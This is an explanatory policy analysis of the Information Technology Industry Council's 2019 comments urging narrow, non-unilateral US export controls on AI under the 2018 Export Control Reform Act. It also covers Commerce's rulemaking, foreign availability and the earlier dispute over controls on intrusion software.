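# ITI's opposition to broad AI export controls in the 2018–2019 emerging technologies rulemaking

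## The 2018 export control law and Commerce's request for comments

An export control requires a government licence before an item, software or technical know-how goes to a foreign country or person. In August 2018 the US Congress ordered the executive branch to identify "emerging technologies" that matter to national security and control their export. That November the Commerce Department asked the public how it should identify them, and listed artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning among 14 candidate categories. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of large technology companies, replied in January 2019. It wanted narrow controls tied to defined security aims and objected to unilateral US controls.

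### How a US export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. It does so under the Export Administration Regulations, the core of which is the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a description of the item and a reason for control. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the entry, the destination, the buyer and the use.

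Items missing from the list are still regulated, though lightly. Nearly everything of US origin is "subject to" the regulations, so BIS can require a licence for an unlisted product if it is going to an embargoed country or to a buyer involved in weapons proliferation. The AI technologies that Commerce asked about in 2018 were unlisted, and Commerce was considering whether to add some of them to the list.

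Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in the Congressional Research Service study *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, report that only 0.4% of US exports by value, or $6.3 billion, needed a licence in 2019. About 13.7% of exports were on the control list and needed a licence for some destinations, but most of those shipments went to other destinations or fell under an exception. BIS approved roughly 85% of the 32,993 applications for tangible items that year, denied just over 1%, and returned the rest without action. The denial rate is a poor measure of the burden of controls, because exporters often don't file applications they know would fail.

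The deemed export rule is the more awkward part of the system for a software company. If a US firm releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. An engineer from China working in California may therefore need a licence to read a design document that colleagues can read without one. Chinese nationals accounted for about 44% of the deemed export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019, according to Fergusson and colleagues.

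Most entries on the Commerce Control List implement multilateral controls, which the members of an international regime agree to impose together. The most relevant regime here is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods but cannot block one another's sales. BIS can also impose unilateral controls, which only the United States applies. The standing objection to unilateral controls is foreign availability. If a buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere, the control does not keep the buyer from getting one, and the American seller loses the business. Since 1969, Congress has told the government to consider foreign availability.

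### ITI and its members

ITI dates from 1916, as Strayer (2022) noted in House testimony for the association. It had 64 member companies in March 2019, according to *Written Testimony of Josh Kallmer* (Kallmer, 2019), which ITI's executive vice president of policy gave to a Senate subcommittee that month. The members made hardware, software, semiconductors and network equipment, or ran internet and other digital services. MacRumors' *Industry Group Representing Apple, Google, Amazon and Others Releases User Privacy Framework* (2018) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook among them.

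These companies had a direct stake in sales to China. Kallmer put 2018 US exports of information and communications goods to China at nearly $21 billion. He complained at length about Chinese practices, including forced joint ventures and intrusive security reviews. He also said that ITI had worked with policymakers on export control reform and foreign-investment review, so ITI was already involved in this policy area when Commerce opened its inquiry.

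The Information Technology Industry Council (2018) had already stated its general position on AI in a submission on federal research strategy dated 26 October 2018, less than four weeks before Commerce's request appeared. The council urged the government to be cautious about adopting new laws or regulations that might impede AI development, and asked for more public research funding. The submission did not mention export controls.

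### Section 1758

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Much of it gave a permanent legal basis to existing regulations, which presidents had kept in force under emergency powers after the previous statute lapsed in 2001. Section 1758 was the part that alarmed technology companies.

Section 1758, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, directs the President to lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies. A technology qualifies only if it is "essential to the national security of the United States" and existing controls do not already cover it. The agencies must draw on public and classified information, on the government's reviews of foreign investments and on Commerce's technical advisory committees. They must also give the public notice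 and a chance to comment, and weigh three things:

- how far other countries have got with the technology;
- what controls might do to work on it in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must set an export control on it. Commerce has wide discretion over how strict the control is, but it must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. Commerce need not require a licence in some cases, such as when a company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers, or when it contributes to an industry standards body. The State Department must then propose that the relevant multilateral regime control the technology too. If the regime has not done so after three years, the government may reconsider its unilateral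 control.

Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "national security", so the main limit on which technologies the law covered was the word "essential". The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) read that word as a deliberate narrowing, since Congress could have covered any technology with some bearing on security. It also noted that BIS could have done all of this without Section 1758. BIS had always been able to impose unilateral controls, and since 2012 it had kept a temporary category, the 0Y521 series, for unlisted items that needed quick control. Congress added standards for this work and a requirement that BIS do it.

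It is less clear how much the three factors constrain the government. Akin Gump reads the law as allowing controls on technology that is also developed abroad, but says the duty to consider harm to American research sets "a high bar" for a unilateral control. The statute's wording supports the first point better than the second, because officials must "take into account" each factor, but no level of foreign availability or domestic harm rules out a control. A commenter who showed that a technology was already on sale in several countries would have a strong argument, but not a decisive one.

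### China and foreign-investment review

Section 1758 does not mention China, but few people involved doubted that China was the main concern. *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*, a *China Business Review* article by Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson, traced the worry to Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 strategy for rapidly developing several advanced industries. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in April 2018, its chairman, Edward Royce, said that it closed gaps through which AI and advanced semiconductors could reach adversaries such as Beijing. The law requires, at a minimum, a licence for exports of designated technologies to countries under a US arms embargo. China is under such an embargo, so any technology that the government designates will need a licence for China unless an exception applies.

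The section originated in a different bill, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which reformed the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that screens foreign investments for security risks. As introduced in late 2017, the bill would also have let CFIUS review outbound deals that transferred intellectual property, such as an American company's joint venture abroad. According to Akin Gump, a consensus formed against this idea because it would have covered many harmless ventures and missed sales of the same technology. Congress instead addressed the problem through the export control system, and ECRA's statement of policy now calls for regulating the release of critical technologies "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction".

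The link between the two laws gave designation further consequences, because any technology that BIS controls under Section 1758 automatically becomes a "critical technology" for CFIUS. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Interim Regulations for FIRRMA Pilot Program* (2018), a pilot programme starting on 10 November 2018 extended CFIUS review to some minority investments in companies that make critical technologies for use in any of 27 listed industries. The programme applied if a foreign investor gained access to non-public technical information, a board seat or observer's place, or a say in decisions about the technology. The parties had to file a declaration at least 45 days before closing, and failure to file could cost them up to the full value of the deal. The programme covered investors from every country because, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Determination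 and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018), investors were becoming better at hiding security concerns, for example by routing money through other jurisdictions.

A new entry on the Commerce Control List could therefore require an AI start-up in one of those industries to get licences for some exports and for some of its own staff. The start-up could also have to file with the federal government before taking money from, for example, a Canadian fund that wanted a board seat.

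People also disagreed about what counted as security. Fergusson and colleagues call ECRA the first export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as a component of national security. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, argued in November 2018 that manufacturing jobs and the defence industrial base were one problem. Companies had some reason to fear that a security law might be used for trade policy.

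### The request of 19 November 2018

Commerce's first public step was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM), a request for comment that an agency issues before drafting a rule. The notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), proposed no controls. It asked for comments on how to define emerging technology; what criteria would identify the specific technologies important to national security; where to look for them; what other categories deserved review; how far the technologies had developed in the United States and elsewhere; how controls would affect US technological leadership; and any other approach, including how mature a technology should be before the government considers controlling it.

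Two details of the request matter for the comments that followed. BIS used the statutory word "essential" to describe its task, but in several questions it referred to technologies "important" to national security, which is a looser test. The questions on foreign development and US leadership closely follow the first two statutory factors, but BIS did not ask directly, in any of its seven questions, whether a control would work.

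The 14 categories were biotechnology; AI and machine learning; position, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing; robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance. BIS listed 11 sub-headings under AI and machine learning, more than under any other category.

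| Sub-heading under AI and machine learning | Examples BIS gave |
|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | brain modelling, time series prediction, classification |
| Evolution and genetic computation | genetic algorithms, genetic programming |
| Reinforcement learning | none |
| Computer vision | object recognition, image understanding |
| Expert systems | decision support systems, teaching systems |
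| Speech and audio processing | speech recognition and production |
| Natural language processing | machine translation |
| Planning | scheduling, game playing |
| Audio and video manipulation | voice cloning, deepfakes |
| AI cloud technologies | none |
| AI chipsets | none |

The AI category in Commerce's request covered nearly the whole field. It listed scheduling software and machine translation alongside deepfakes, without indicating which uses worried the government. Other categories were also relevant to AI companies, since data analytics included automated analysis algorithms, robotics included swarming, and surveillance included faceprints and voiceprints.

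BIS gave commenters only the headings. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018) pointed out on the day of publication that BIS had not defined any of the terms or explained why it chose them. The firm did find that the inquiry was limited to "technology", the term used in both ECRA and the notice, which in export control law means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. On that reading, "AI chipsets" meant the know-how behind the chips, and the inquiry did not cover physical chips or finished software.

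BIS said that it did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to anything then outside the regulations, such as fundamental research. It would not use the notice to change existing entries on the Commerce Control List, and it left foundational technologies for a separate notice. It said it aimed to identify specific technologies within the 14 categories that could be controlled effectively without harming US leadership in science and industry. A reader inclined to trust BIS could take the categories as areas to search and expect that most of their contents would never be controlled, but BIS did not commit to how narrow the controls would be.

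### The timetable

BIS first allowed 30 days for comments, until 19 December 2018. Akin Gump contrasted this with the 60 days the agency had once given industry to consider controls on spraying and fogging systems. The firm also noted that good answers would have to come from engineers and researchers, who were busy with year-end work and did not normally deal with export rules.

On 28 November, 14 trade associations asked for 90 days to comment in a joint letter, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) posted. ITI signed it, as did the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and BSA, the software industry's group. The associations accepted that "legitimate national security concerns" were behind the law and addressed only the schedule.

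Commerce gave the associations about a third of the extra time they wanted. A Commerce official announced an extension at a public advisory committee meeting on 11 December, as Mondaq (2018) reported the same day. The formal notice, again titled *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), followed on 14 December. The new deadline was 10 January 2019, making the comment period 52 days.

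By then, part of the federal government had shut down for lack of funding. The comments were not publicly available on deadline day, and *Industry group says imposing broad export controls on emerging tech* (Baksh, 2019) was based on copies that Baksh's publication had obtained. *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (Schwarber, 2019) put the number of responses at over 200 on 22 January, and Lichtenbaum and colleagues later found more than 230 posted. ITI's comment asked for controls "tailored to meet essential national security objectives" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Industry Urges DoC to Adopt Narrow Tech Export Controls*).

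Lichtenbaum and colleagues expected a proposed rule around the end of summer 2019. Commerce was still reviewing the comments on 23 September, when the law firm Debevoise published *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on “Emerging Technologies”?* (2019).

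## ITI's case for narrow controls on AI

The details of ITI's January 2019 comments come from two secondary accounts. MeriTalk, which covers federal technology policy, quoted from the comments and listed ITI's requests. Lichtenbaum and colleagues named ITI among the commenters that wanted BIS to define "essential" strictly and narrowly. Neither account includes any remark by ITI specifically about AI, so its position on AI is inferred from its requests across all 14 categories.

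ITI asked BIS to:

- define the national security objectives of any new controls;
- tailor the controls to those objectives;
- leave established technologies alone;
- keep trade policy out of export controls.

ITI also said it supported the government's security goals. It objected to "overly-broad unilateral control of technologies", which it expected to make US companies less competitive abroad and less able to lead in core technologies. The phrase combines two separate objections, one to broad controls and one to controls that the US imposes alone.

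ITI's case against broad AI controls has four premises, which are not equally strong. ITI argued that the law covers only technologies essential to security, that an established technology is not an emerging one, that broad controls harm security by harming companies, and that trade aims are not security aims.

### What "essential" rules out

The first premise is correct as a reading of the statute. But nobody can judge whether a technology is essential without knowing what it is essential for, and BIS, as a Law360 article observed, had not described any threat that existing controls failed to address. BIS did give general examples of what would make a technology essential, such as a potential use in weapons, intelligence collection or terrorism, or a qualitative military or intelligence advantage for the United States. But almost any AI technique, including machine translation, has a potential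 use in intelligence collection. ITI's request for defined objectives was therefore reasonable even from the perspective of someone who wanted strict controls.

Other commenters tried to write the limit into a definition. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and United Technologies, according to Lichtenbaum and colleagues, proposed covering only technologies "required" for developing "specific and identifiable" weapons, intelligence applications or other tools. The Internet Association's *Comments on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) contained a fuller version. This trade group, whose members included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, would have counted a technology as emerging only if it met all of these conditions:

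- it is required for developing items that give the United States a specific and identifiable military advantage;
- those items are essential to national security and missing from both the Commerce Control List and the State Department's munitions list;
- the technology is not available or in production in any foreign country;
- it is not know-how for producing items, or for using items already in production.

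Very little AI would have met this test for export controls. The test would have excluded a technology that gave the United States an intelligence advantage but no military one, although BIS had expressly mentioned intelligence. It would also have exempted any technology with even one foreign producer, whereas the statute only requires officials to consider foreign development. ITI reportedly asked for controls "tailored to meet essential national security objectives", which was a looser standard and closer to the law.

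However, ITI could do little to enforce its reading. In *AI Export Controls*, a study in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Cremean (2025) argues that policymakers, with China in mind, deliberately drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively. Because courts uphold agencies' decisions on exports, as Cremean also finds, the agencies in practice decide what is essential.

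### Old fields with new frontiers

The second premise was the most common in the docket. Amazon told BIS that five of the agency's categories, including AI and machine learning, were "not emerging" but "ubiquitous" after decades of development. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, pointed out that companies had used expert systems since at least the 1980s and that natural language processing dated from the 1950s. According to Debevoise, commenters said neural networks, deep learning and computer vision had moved past fundamental research into wide commercial use.

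These facts are true, but they are not enough to support the commenters' argument, because a field's age is little evidence of how mature its newest products are. A 1954 demonstration of machine translation is not a reason to treat a 2018 language model as mature. The Center for Data Innovation itself acknowledged that the technologies were "seeing new advancements".

In October 2018, ITI had also described AI quite differently, as a "new emerging technology" that was "constantly evolving and improving", in its submission on federal research strategy, which appears in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). When discussing the government's role in funding long-term, high-risk research, the submission also recommended public investment in natural language processing and perception technology. This suggests that ITI could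 not plausibly have meant that AI as a whole was established, though the two descriptions don't flatly contradict each other, because the submission used "emerging" in its everyday sense and answered a different question.

A control can also apply only to frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's now-defunct 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered the model weights (the learned numerical parameters) of certain advanced models but not the rest of machine learning.

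The premise has two further legal problems. First, BIS's November 2018 notice described emerging technologies as ones that might be missing from the control lists because the government had not yet evaluated their effect on national security, so an old technology could still count as emerging if the government had not assessed it. Second, a company that proved its technology was mature might only have moved it into the "foundational" category, which Section 1758 also covers.

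Some commenters also objected to controls on technologies that were still early in development. Debevoise reports that some suggested a technology should not count as emerging until it has a viable proof of concept. Roberts, a policy director at Intel, wrote that controls could slow down a technology that was not fully developed. Schwarber reported that IBM told BIS both that many of its categories included "longstanding and widely used technologies" and that nascent fields such as quantum computing needed a "do no harm principle". Each argument is reasonable by itself, but together they would let BIS act only between proof of concept and commercial release, which can be a very short time for AI software.

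Congress presumably created a permanent process for identifying emerging technologies so that officials could act before those technologies became widespread. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) later objected to waiting, criticising a bureaucracy that imposes no controls on an emerging technology "until that technology is being weaponized". It wanted pre-emptive controls on transfers that "may appear benign today". The committee's view in 2024 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, but the case for acting early does not depend on it, because a control can do little to keep a technology from anyone once it is on general sale.

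But early controls conflict with ITI's first two requests. Officials will often be unable to name the military use that makes an immature technology essential, and they will struggle to tailor a control to a use that doesn't exist yet. *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, a submission from CSER, a Cambridge research centre, recommended sunset clauses, which would help somewhat. BIS could impose an early control based on a guess, and the control would lapse unless someone later justified it.

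"Established" seems to be a poor test for AI. The better argument is that BIS cannot usefully restrict a product that customers around the world already have, however old the technology is.

### The competitiveness argument

ITI's warning about competitiveness depends on the claim that controls reduce foreign sales, leaving less money for research, and that less research erodes the US lead and makes the country less secure. Strayer made the last point for ITI in 2022, when he told a House panel that "U.S. national security depends on continued U.S. technological leadership".

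Other commenters explained the earlier steps in this argument. The Center for Data Innovation expected foreign firms to take the sales that American companies lost, along with the revenue that would have funded research. The R Street Institute's *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce* emphasised that developers around the world were building AI applications on American software libraries and cloud services, such as TensorFlow and Amazon Web Services. The think tank regarded this as an advantage that the government should be very cautious about endangering. The Internet Association argued that a licence requirement often amounts to a ban, because small companies lack the staff to apply and because hiring and research decisions move faster than licensing.

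The effect of AI controls on hiring may matter more than their effect on sales. The deemed export rule would extend those controls to foreign engineers in the United States. Google asked for an exemption from that rule, citing recruitment and retention, and Facebook called AI research "inherently international".

Matheny (2019), writing as director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, made a similar point, though he had no product to sell. He noted that immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers and included many of the world's top AI researchers. He expected fewer such researchers to come, and many to leave, if controls affected who could work on AI and what they could share with colleagues. He also worried that constraints on sharing would alienate the research community from a government that already had a "fragile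 relationship" with leading AI firms.

Matheny's main historical example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. By his account, export controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for it, and China substituted processors of its own design. The machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese chip industry gained about as much, along with technical experience.

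This is decent evidence that a control can backfire, but it is only one case, and it doesn't show what China would have done if it had kept receiving Intel chips. The Internet Association cited US controls on commercial satellites in the late 1990s as another warning, but gave no figures. More recently, USCBC, a council of about 270 American companies doing business in China, reported that broad chip controls had cut its members' revenue, led to layoffs and forced some to curtail research. Those members want looser rules, but they also know firsthand how the controls affected their businesses.

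The argument is incomplete even if every step is correct, because it leaves out the harm a control may do to a rival military, which may be much greater than the revenue US firms lose. Matheny, for example, opposed most controls on AI software and thought controls on AI chips undesirable for the time being, but he called chip-making equipment an effective target, even though American firms held 47% of that market and would presumably lose sales.

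His reason was that the equipment is hard to copy. A set of the latest lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, cost $120 million, and equipping one plant typically cost over $10 billion. The machines were too large and fragile to smuggle easily, and nearly all the producers were in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Existing controls on the equipment had not led buyers to develop substitutes.

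Whether an export control is a good idea depends at least as much on how much it denies the other side as on lost revenue, and controls on general AI software in 2019 would probably have denied very little. The competitiveness argument is a strong reason against controlling "neural networks" as a category, but a weak one against controlling a specific military tool with few foreign customers, which would barely affect anyone's research budget. ITI allowed for this difference by objecting to *overly broad* control, but left open how much breadth is too much. It was still using the competitiveness argument in December 2024, when it signed a letter, posted by the trade association SIIA (2024), that urged the Biden administration to reconsider draft AI controls and warned against "stifling American innovation".

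### Trade policy and security policy

ITI had reason to suspect that trade policy would influence the controls. Lichtenbaum and colleagues observed that many of the 14 categories related to sectors in Made in China 2025. The overlap proves little, since any list of militarily useful advanced technologies would include many promising industries. But the White House was also describing manufacturing jobs as a security matter, and together these made companies nervous.

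The request is hard to reconcile with ITI's competitiveness argument. If America's security depends on the commercial success of its technology companies, then holding back their Chinese competitors looks like a security measure. Peter Navarro made the same kind of argument for factory jobs that ITI made for software exports. Because ITI treats economic strength as part of security when it argues against controls, it can't easily exclude economic strength when others argue for them.

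The statute partly resolves this apparent inconsistency. Under the second of its three factors, harm to American technological development counts against a control. None of the three counts a foreign company's lost market share as a benefit. ITI could therefore consistently ask officials to consider a control's damage to the American economy while opposing controls intended to cause economic damage abroad.

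Other parts of ECRA are less helpful to ITI, because the act counts economic security as part of national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 2024 report went further and proposed using export controls to move production of emerging technologies away from China. ITI's last premise is therefore mostly a policy preference that ECRA does not clearly require, though it is sensible because allies are unlikely to join a control they see as protectionist.

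### How far other commenters would have gone

Nearly every technology company and association that commented wanted narrow controls, but they disagreed about what those controls should cover. The Center for Data Innovation urged Commerce to exclude AI and machine learning from export controls altogether, arguing that the vast majority of uses would be civilian and that the technologies were already widely used. This goes well beyond any position ITI is reported to have taken. It is also hard to reconcile with the statute, since an overwhelmingly civilian technology can have a few military applications that are essential to security.

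BSA (2019) asked for an explicit exemption for commercially available technologies and software. According to MeriTalk, it argued that software does not fall under "emerging technologies". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later rejected that reading, stating in a document on biotechnology controls that emerging technologies can include software and physical goods, and citing a 2019 rule as an example. BSA's practical argument was stronger. FreightWaves' *BIS urged to ‘narrowly target’ emerging tech* quotes BSA's policy director, Christian Troncoso, as saying that BIS might struggle to find clear technical parameters for general-purpose technologies that threaten security only in particular uses.

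Microsoft proposed avoiding that difficulty by basing controls on the end use or end user and letting companies share the technology internally. In a later proposal with OpenAI, Microsoft (2020) suggested building protections into the technology to guard against harmful uses while keeping it available for beneficial ones. This would restrict less trade than controlling every export of a listed technology, and it would leave much of the enforcement to the companies selling the product.

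ITI's members sold AI products and services, as did most of the companies that filed their own comments, so they would have had reason to call AI too widespread to control even if it wasn't. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is worth checking whether anyone who didn't sell AI agreed.

Matheny agreed on software, where he thought controls were unlikely to work because software is easy to steal or transfer and a legal definition covering algorithms, model parameters and datasets is impractical to write. He added that a vague rule would lead conscientious researchers to share too little and brazen ones to exploit the ambiguity. A later paper from CSET recommended no new controls on general-purpose AI software and found that existing rules covered highly application-specific software and trained algorithms. In 2025, Cremean, a former Marine Corps officer, similarly concluded that many controls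 on AI software would be ineffective and that any future ones should be narrow.

Matheny agreed with ITI only in part. He did not argue that AI was too old to control, and he supported controls in rare cases where AI technologies are prone to misuse by authoritarian states, including biometric technologies for mass surveillance, components of automated censorship tools, and products designed for police and intelligence agencies. Independent experts therefore supported ITI's conclusion about software in general, but gave little support to the claim that AI was an established technology.

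### Computer vision as a worked example

Neither account of ITI's comments mentions computer vision, one of the AI sub-headings in BIS's notice, so what follows applies ITI's general requests to it.

ITI first asks BIS to define the objective of a control. For example, BIS might want to keep a foreign military from automatically locating missile launchers in satellite and drone images. That objective is specific and fits BIS's own examples of weapons and intelligence uses. "Preserving US leadership in computer vision" would be too broad, because it doesn't specify a threat and would justify controlling anything.

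Tailoring the control then excludes most of the field, because photo-sorting apps, factory inspection systems and general image-recognition libraries have no particular connection with missile launchers. BIS could still control software trained to recognise military targets, the labelled images used to train it, and the know-how for building it. It could also limit the licence requirement to certain destinations, as the Internet Association suggested for new controls generally. In January 2020, BIS similarly restricted certain software for analysing satellite images, though under a separate temporary authority, as the law firm Paul Hastings noted.

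A narrow control would not stop a foreign military with a general image-recognition library and its own photographs of launchers from training the tool itself. The control would deny it a finished product and some expertise, which might delay it by months or years, depending on its engineers. Microsoft's end-user approach would help by stopping American firms from knowingly supplying that military, but it would not affect software the military could download anonymously.

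The effect of ITI's proposed exemption for established technologies depends on whether it applies to techniques or to products and specific capabilities. The Internet Association told BIS that object recognition was already in widespread global commercial use. If that exempts the technique, it also exempts targeting software and eliminates the tailored control, because a program that finds launchers may work in much the same way as an ordinary image classifier. ITI's requests are consistent with one another only if the exemption applies to products and specific capabilities, so that it covers the ordinary classifier but not the targeting software.

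The bar on using export controls for trade policy would exclude a control meant to stop Chinese camera makers from winning customers, but not the targeting control, whose purpose is unrelated to market share.

Facial recognition is a harder case because Matheny's reason for restricting biometric surveillance was largely human rights, which is neither a trade aim nor obviously an "essential national security objective" in ITI's phrase. Under ITI's requests, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have had to tie facial recognition to a defined security threat or use some other legal basis, such as its existing controls on crime-control equipment. BIS (2024) later proposed two new unilateral controls on facial recognition, citing national security and foreign policy interests.

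## ITI's case against controls imposed by the United States alone

ITI objected to "overly-broad unilateral control of technologies" partly because American companies would face rules their foreign competitors did not. The reported parts of its comments contain little of its reasoning, but other trade associations explained the same objection in detail. ITI had also opposed a US rule in 2016 that implemented an agreement with allies, so it is harder to tell how much it mattered to ITI that the new controls would be unilateral.

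### Unilateral, multilateral and plurilateral controls

Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, distinguishes plurilateral controls from unilateral and multilateral ones. Like-minded countries impose plurilateral controls with some coordination outside the multilateral regimes, ideally with every country that makes the item taking part. Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama and now advises companies as a trade lawyer.

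The United States has coordinated its controls with allies since 1949. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* describes CoCom, the informal Cold War body in which NATO members and other aligned states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom members coordinated on individual licences, according to Wolf, but members of today's regimes each decide their own. A multilateral control may therefore be uneven, because two countries can list the same item and reach opposite decisions about the same buyer.

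Unilateral US controls can also cover some foreign products that contain American parts or were made with American technology, software or equipment. Wolf calls such controls extraterritorial. They can take away a buyer's foreign alternative without the consent of the government concerned.

### Foreign availability

Suppose BIS requires a licence before an American company can send a chip design to a Chinese customer, and a Japanese company can supply a comparable design without one. The customer buys the Japanese design. The control hasn't kept the technology from China, and the American company has lost the sale. The Japanese company can spend the revenue on its next design. If this continues, the best designs may come from Japan, where the US government has less say over who gets them.

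The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019) told BIS that the damage could begin before any control existed. Its members reported that some multinational customers were already designing products without American chips because they doubted US companies would remain reliable suppliers. Chip buyers also commonly keep two suppliers in different countries, so a replacement may be available immediately. American chip companies spent about 18% of revenue on research, so lost sales would also reduce research. These reports came from companies with an obvious interest, and the association acknowledged that some customers' doubts had nothing to do with export controls.

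How strong this argument is depends on what counts as available. The regulations include a test, which BIS wrote under an older export statute and which Section 1758 does not adopt. According to the eCFR's *Title 15*, an item has foreign availability if:

- the buyer's country makes it or can in fact get it from a third country;
- the source is outside US jurisdiction;
- its quality is comparable, including its performance and service life;
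- there is enough of it to make the US control ineffective.

For China, "enough" means enough to meet its military needs. The President can keep a control on an item that passes the test if removing the control would harm national security, but must then negotiate with the supplying governments to end the foreign availability.

The objection to unilateral controls is strongest for an item that meets all four conditions. A control still limits what the buyer can get if the foreign product is much slower, if its maker can produce only small batches, or if every foreign maker depends on American tools and the US government is willing to use its extraterritorial rules.

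The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted a much easier test for companies to meet. It argued that BIS should generally not control a technology if a company could name a foreign competitor that would readily supply it instead, and give reasonable support for the claim. Its proposed definition of "emerging" also excluded anything under development abroad. Many countries were developing AI in 2019, so this definition would have ruled out nearly all unilateral AI controls, even on products in which American companies were years ahead.

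Foreign availability also changes over time. Wolf thinks unilateral controls are "almost always effective in the short term" in sectors that American companies dominate. But foreign manufacturers can eventually replace American parts and tools, and the controls give them a commercial reason to do so.

### The order in Section 1758

ECRA's policy statement, in the U.S. Code, calls multilateral controls "most effective". Under Section 1758, however, the United States imposes its own control before proposing it to a multilateral regime and before the three-year review.

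The review is a weak safeguard for exporters. The U.S. Code text sets no deadline for the State Department's proposal, and the three years start only once the proposal is made. The control does not lapse after three years, and the responsible agency "may" reconsider it but does not have to. Lichtenbaum and colleagues warned that American companies could face an uneven playing field "for a considerable period, perhaps indefinitely".

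The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to delay every new control until the relevant regime had agreed to it. Failing that, it wanted BIS to propose each unilateral control in the regime's next available cycle and withdraw it after three years without agreement, unless BIS could show a compelling reason to keep it. The request for delay is hard to reconcile with the statute, under which controls came first and regime agreement was sought afterward. Congress set no deadline for imposing controls, so BIS had some room to go slowly, but a general policy of waiting would have reversed that order. The request for withdrawal fits the statute much better, because BIS could have adopted it within its discretion.

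ITI is not reported to have asked for either, so its known position is milder than the chip makers' and easier to defend.

### The intrusion software dispute

If ITI had been concerned mainly about the absence of allies, it should have been fairly comfortable with controls that Wassenaar had already approved. In 2013, Wassenaar's members agreed to control certain items related to internet surveillance equipment and to "intrusion software", which can break into computer systems. In May 2015, BIS proposed a rule to implement those controls.

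ITI's president and chief executive opposed the rule before two House subcommittees in January 2016. In *Written Testimony of Dean C. Garfield*, Garfield (2016) strongly supported the human rights aim of keeping intrusion software from spreading, but argued that the rule would hurt the people who defend computer networks. The rule controlled software that generates, delivers or communicates with intrusion software, rather than intrusion software itself, and experts disagreed about where that line lay or whether it existed. Cautious companies would therefore apply for licences for ordinary security work.

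Garfield said a company might need thousands of licences, and a manager might need one just to discuss a security problem with a colleague down the hall who was not a US or Canadian national. A company could wait months for permission to share information about a threat while attackers kept exploiting the flaw. BIS also proposed to deny licences by default for tools that can exploit previously unknown, or "zero-day", flaws, although defenders need detailed information about the same flaws.

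Garfield asked BIS to withhold the rule and return to Wassenaar to reopen the control. If that failed, he wanted a narrower definition, and he suggested controls based on malicious end use. He also said that simply ignoring the agreement would be neither prudent nor practical.

Allied agreement did not satisfy ITI when the controlled technology was defined broadly. A multilateral control solves only some of the problems of a unilateral one. It stops a foreign competitor from taking a sale that an American company can't make, but the American company still can't freely share controlled know-how with its own foreign engineers. If every Wassenaar member had agreed to control "neural networks", ITI's members would still have been unable to share AI research freely with those engineers.

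Garfield testified that Wassenaar members varied widely in how they carried out the agreement, and he wanted clearer language so that they would all apply it the same way. ITI's complaint was therefore partly about uneven rules, but most of the harms he described would have occurred even if every ally had copied the American rule exactly.

A sceptic could argue that ITI will always find a reason to object, either because allies haven't agreed or because they have agreed to the wrong thing. Garfield's alternatives count against this, but his first choice in practice meant no US rule until a consensus body had renegotiated its text, and he proposed no date by which BIS should act if the talks stalled.

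### The case against waiting

The foreign availability argument tends to leave out the risk of delaying controls. If a technology really is scarce and important, a rival has good reason to buy as much of it as possible while diplomats negotiate. The government cannot recall technical know-how once it has reached a foreign military, whereas an American company can sometimes win back a lost customer.

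The regimes also decide by consensus, so each member has a veto, and Russia belongs to Wassenaar. Wolf says Wassenaar began to break down in 2021, as Russia and others blocked the addition of new technologies. If the United States had granted the Semiconductor Industry Association's request for delay, Russia could have prevented it from imposing new controls on technologies that Wassenaar covers. In spring 2024, individual members began adopting controls on chip production, quantum computing and additive manufacturing that Wolf thinks the full group would have agreed to in earlier years.

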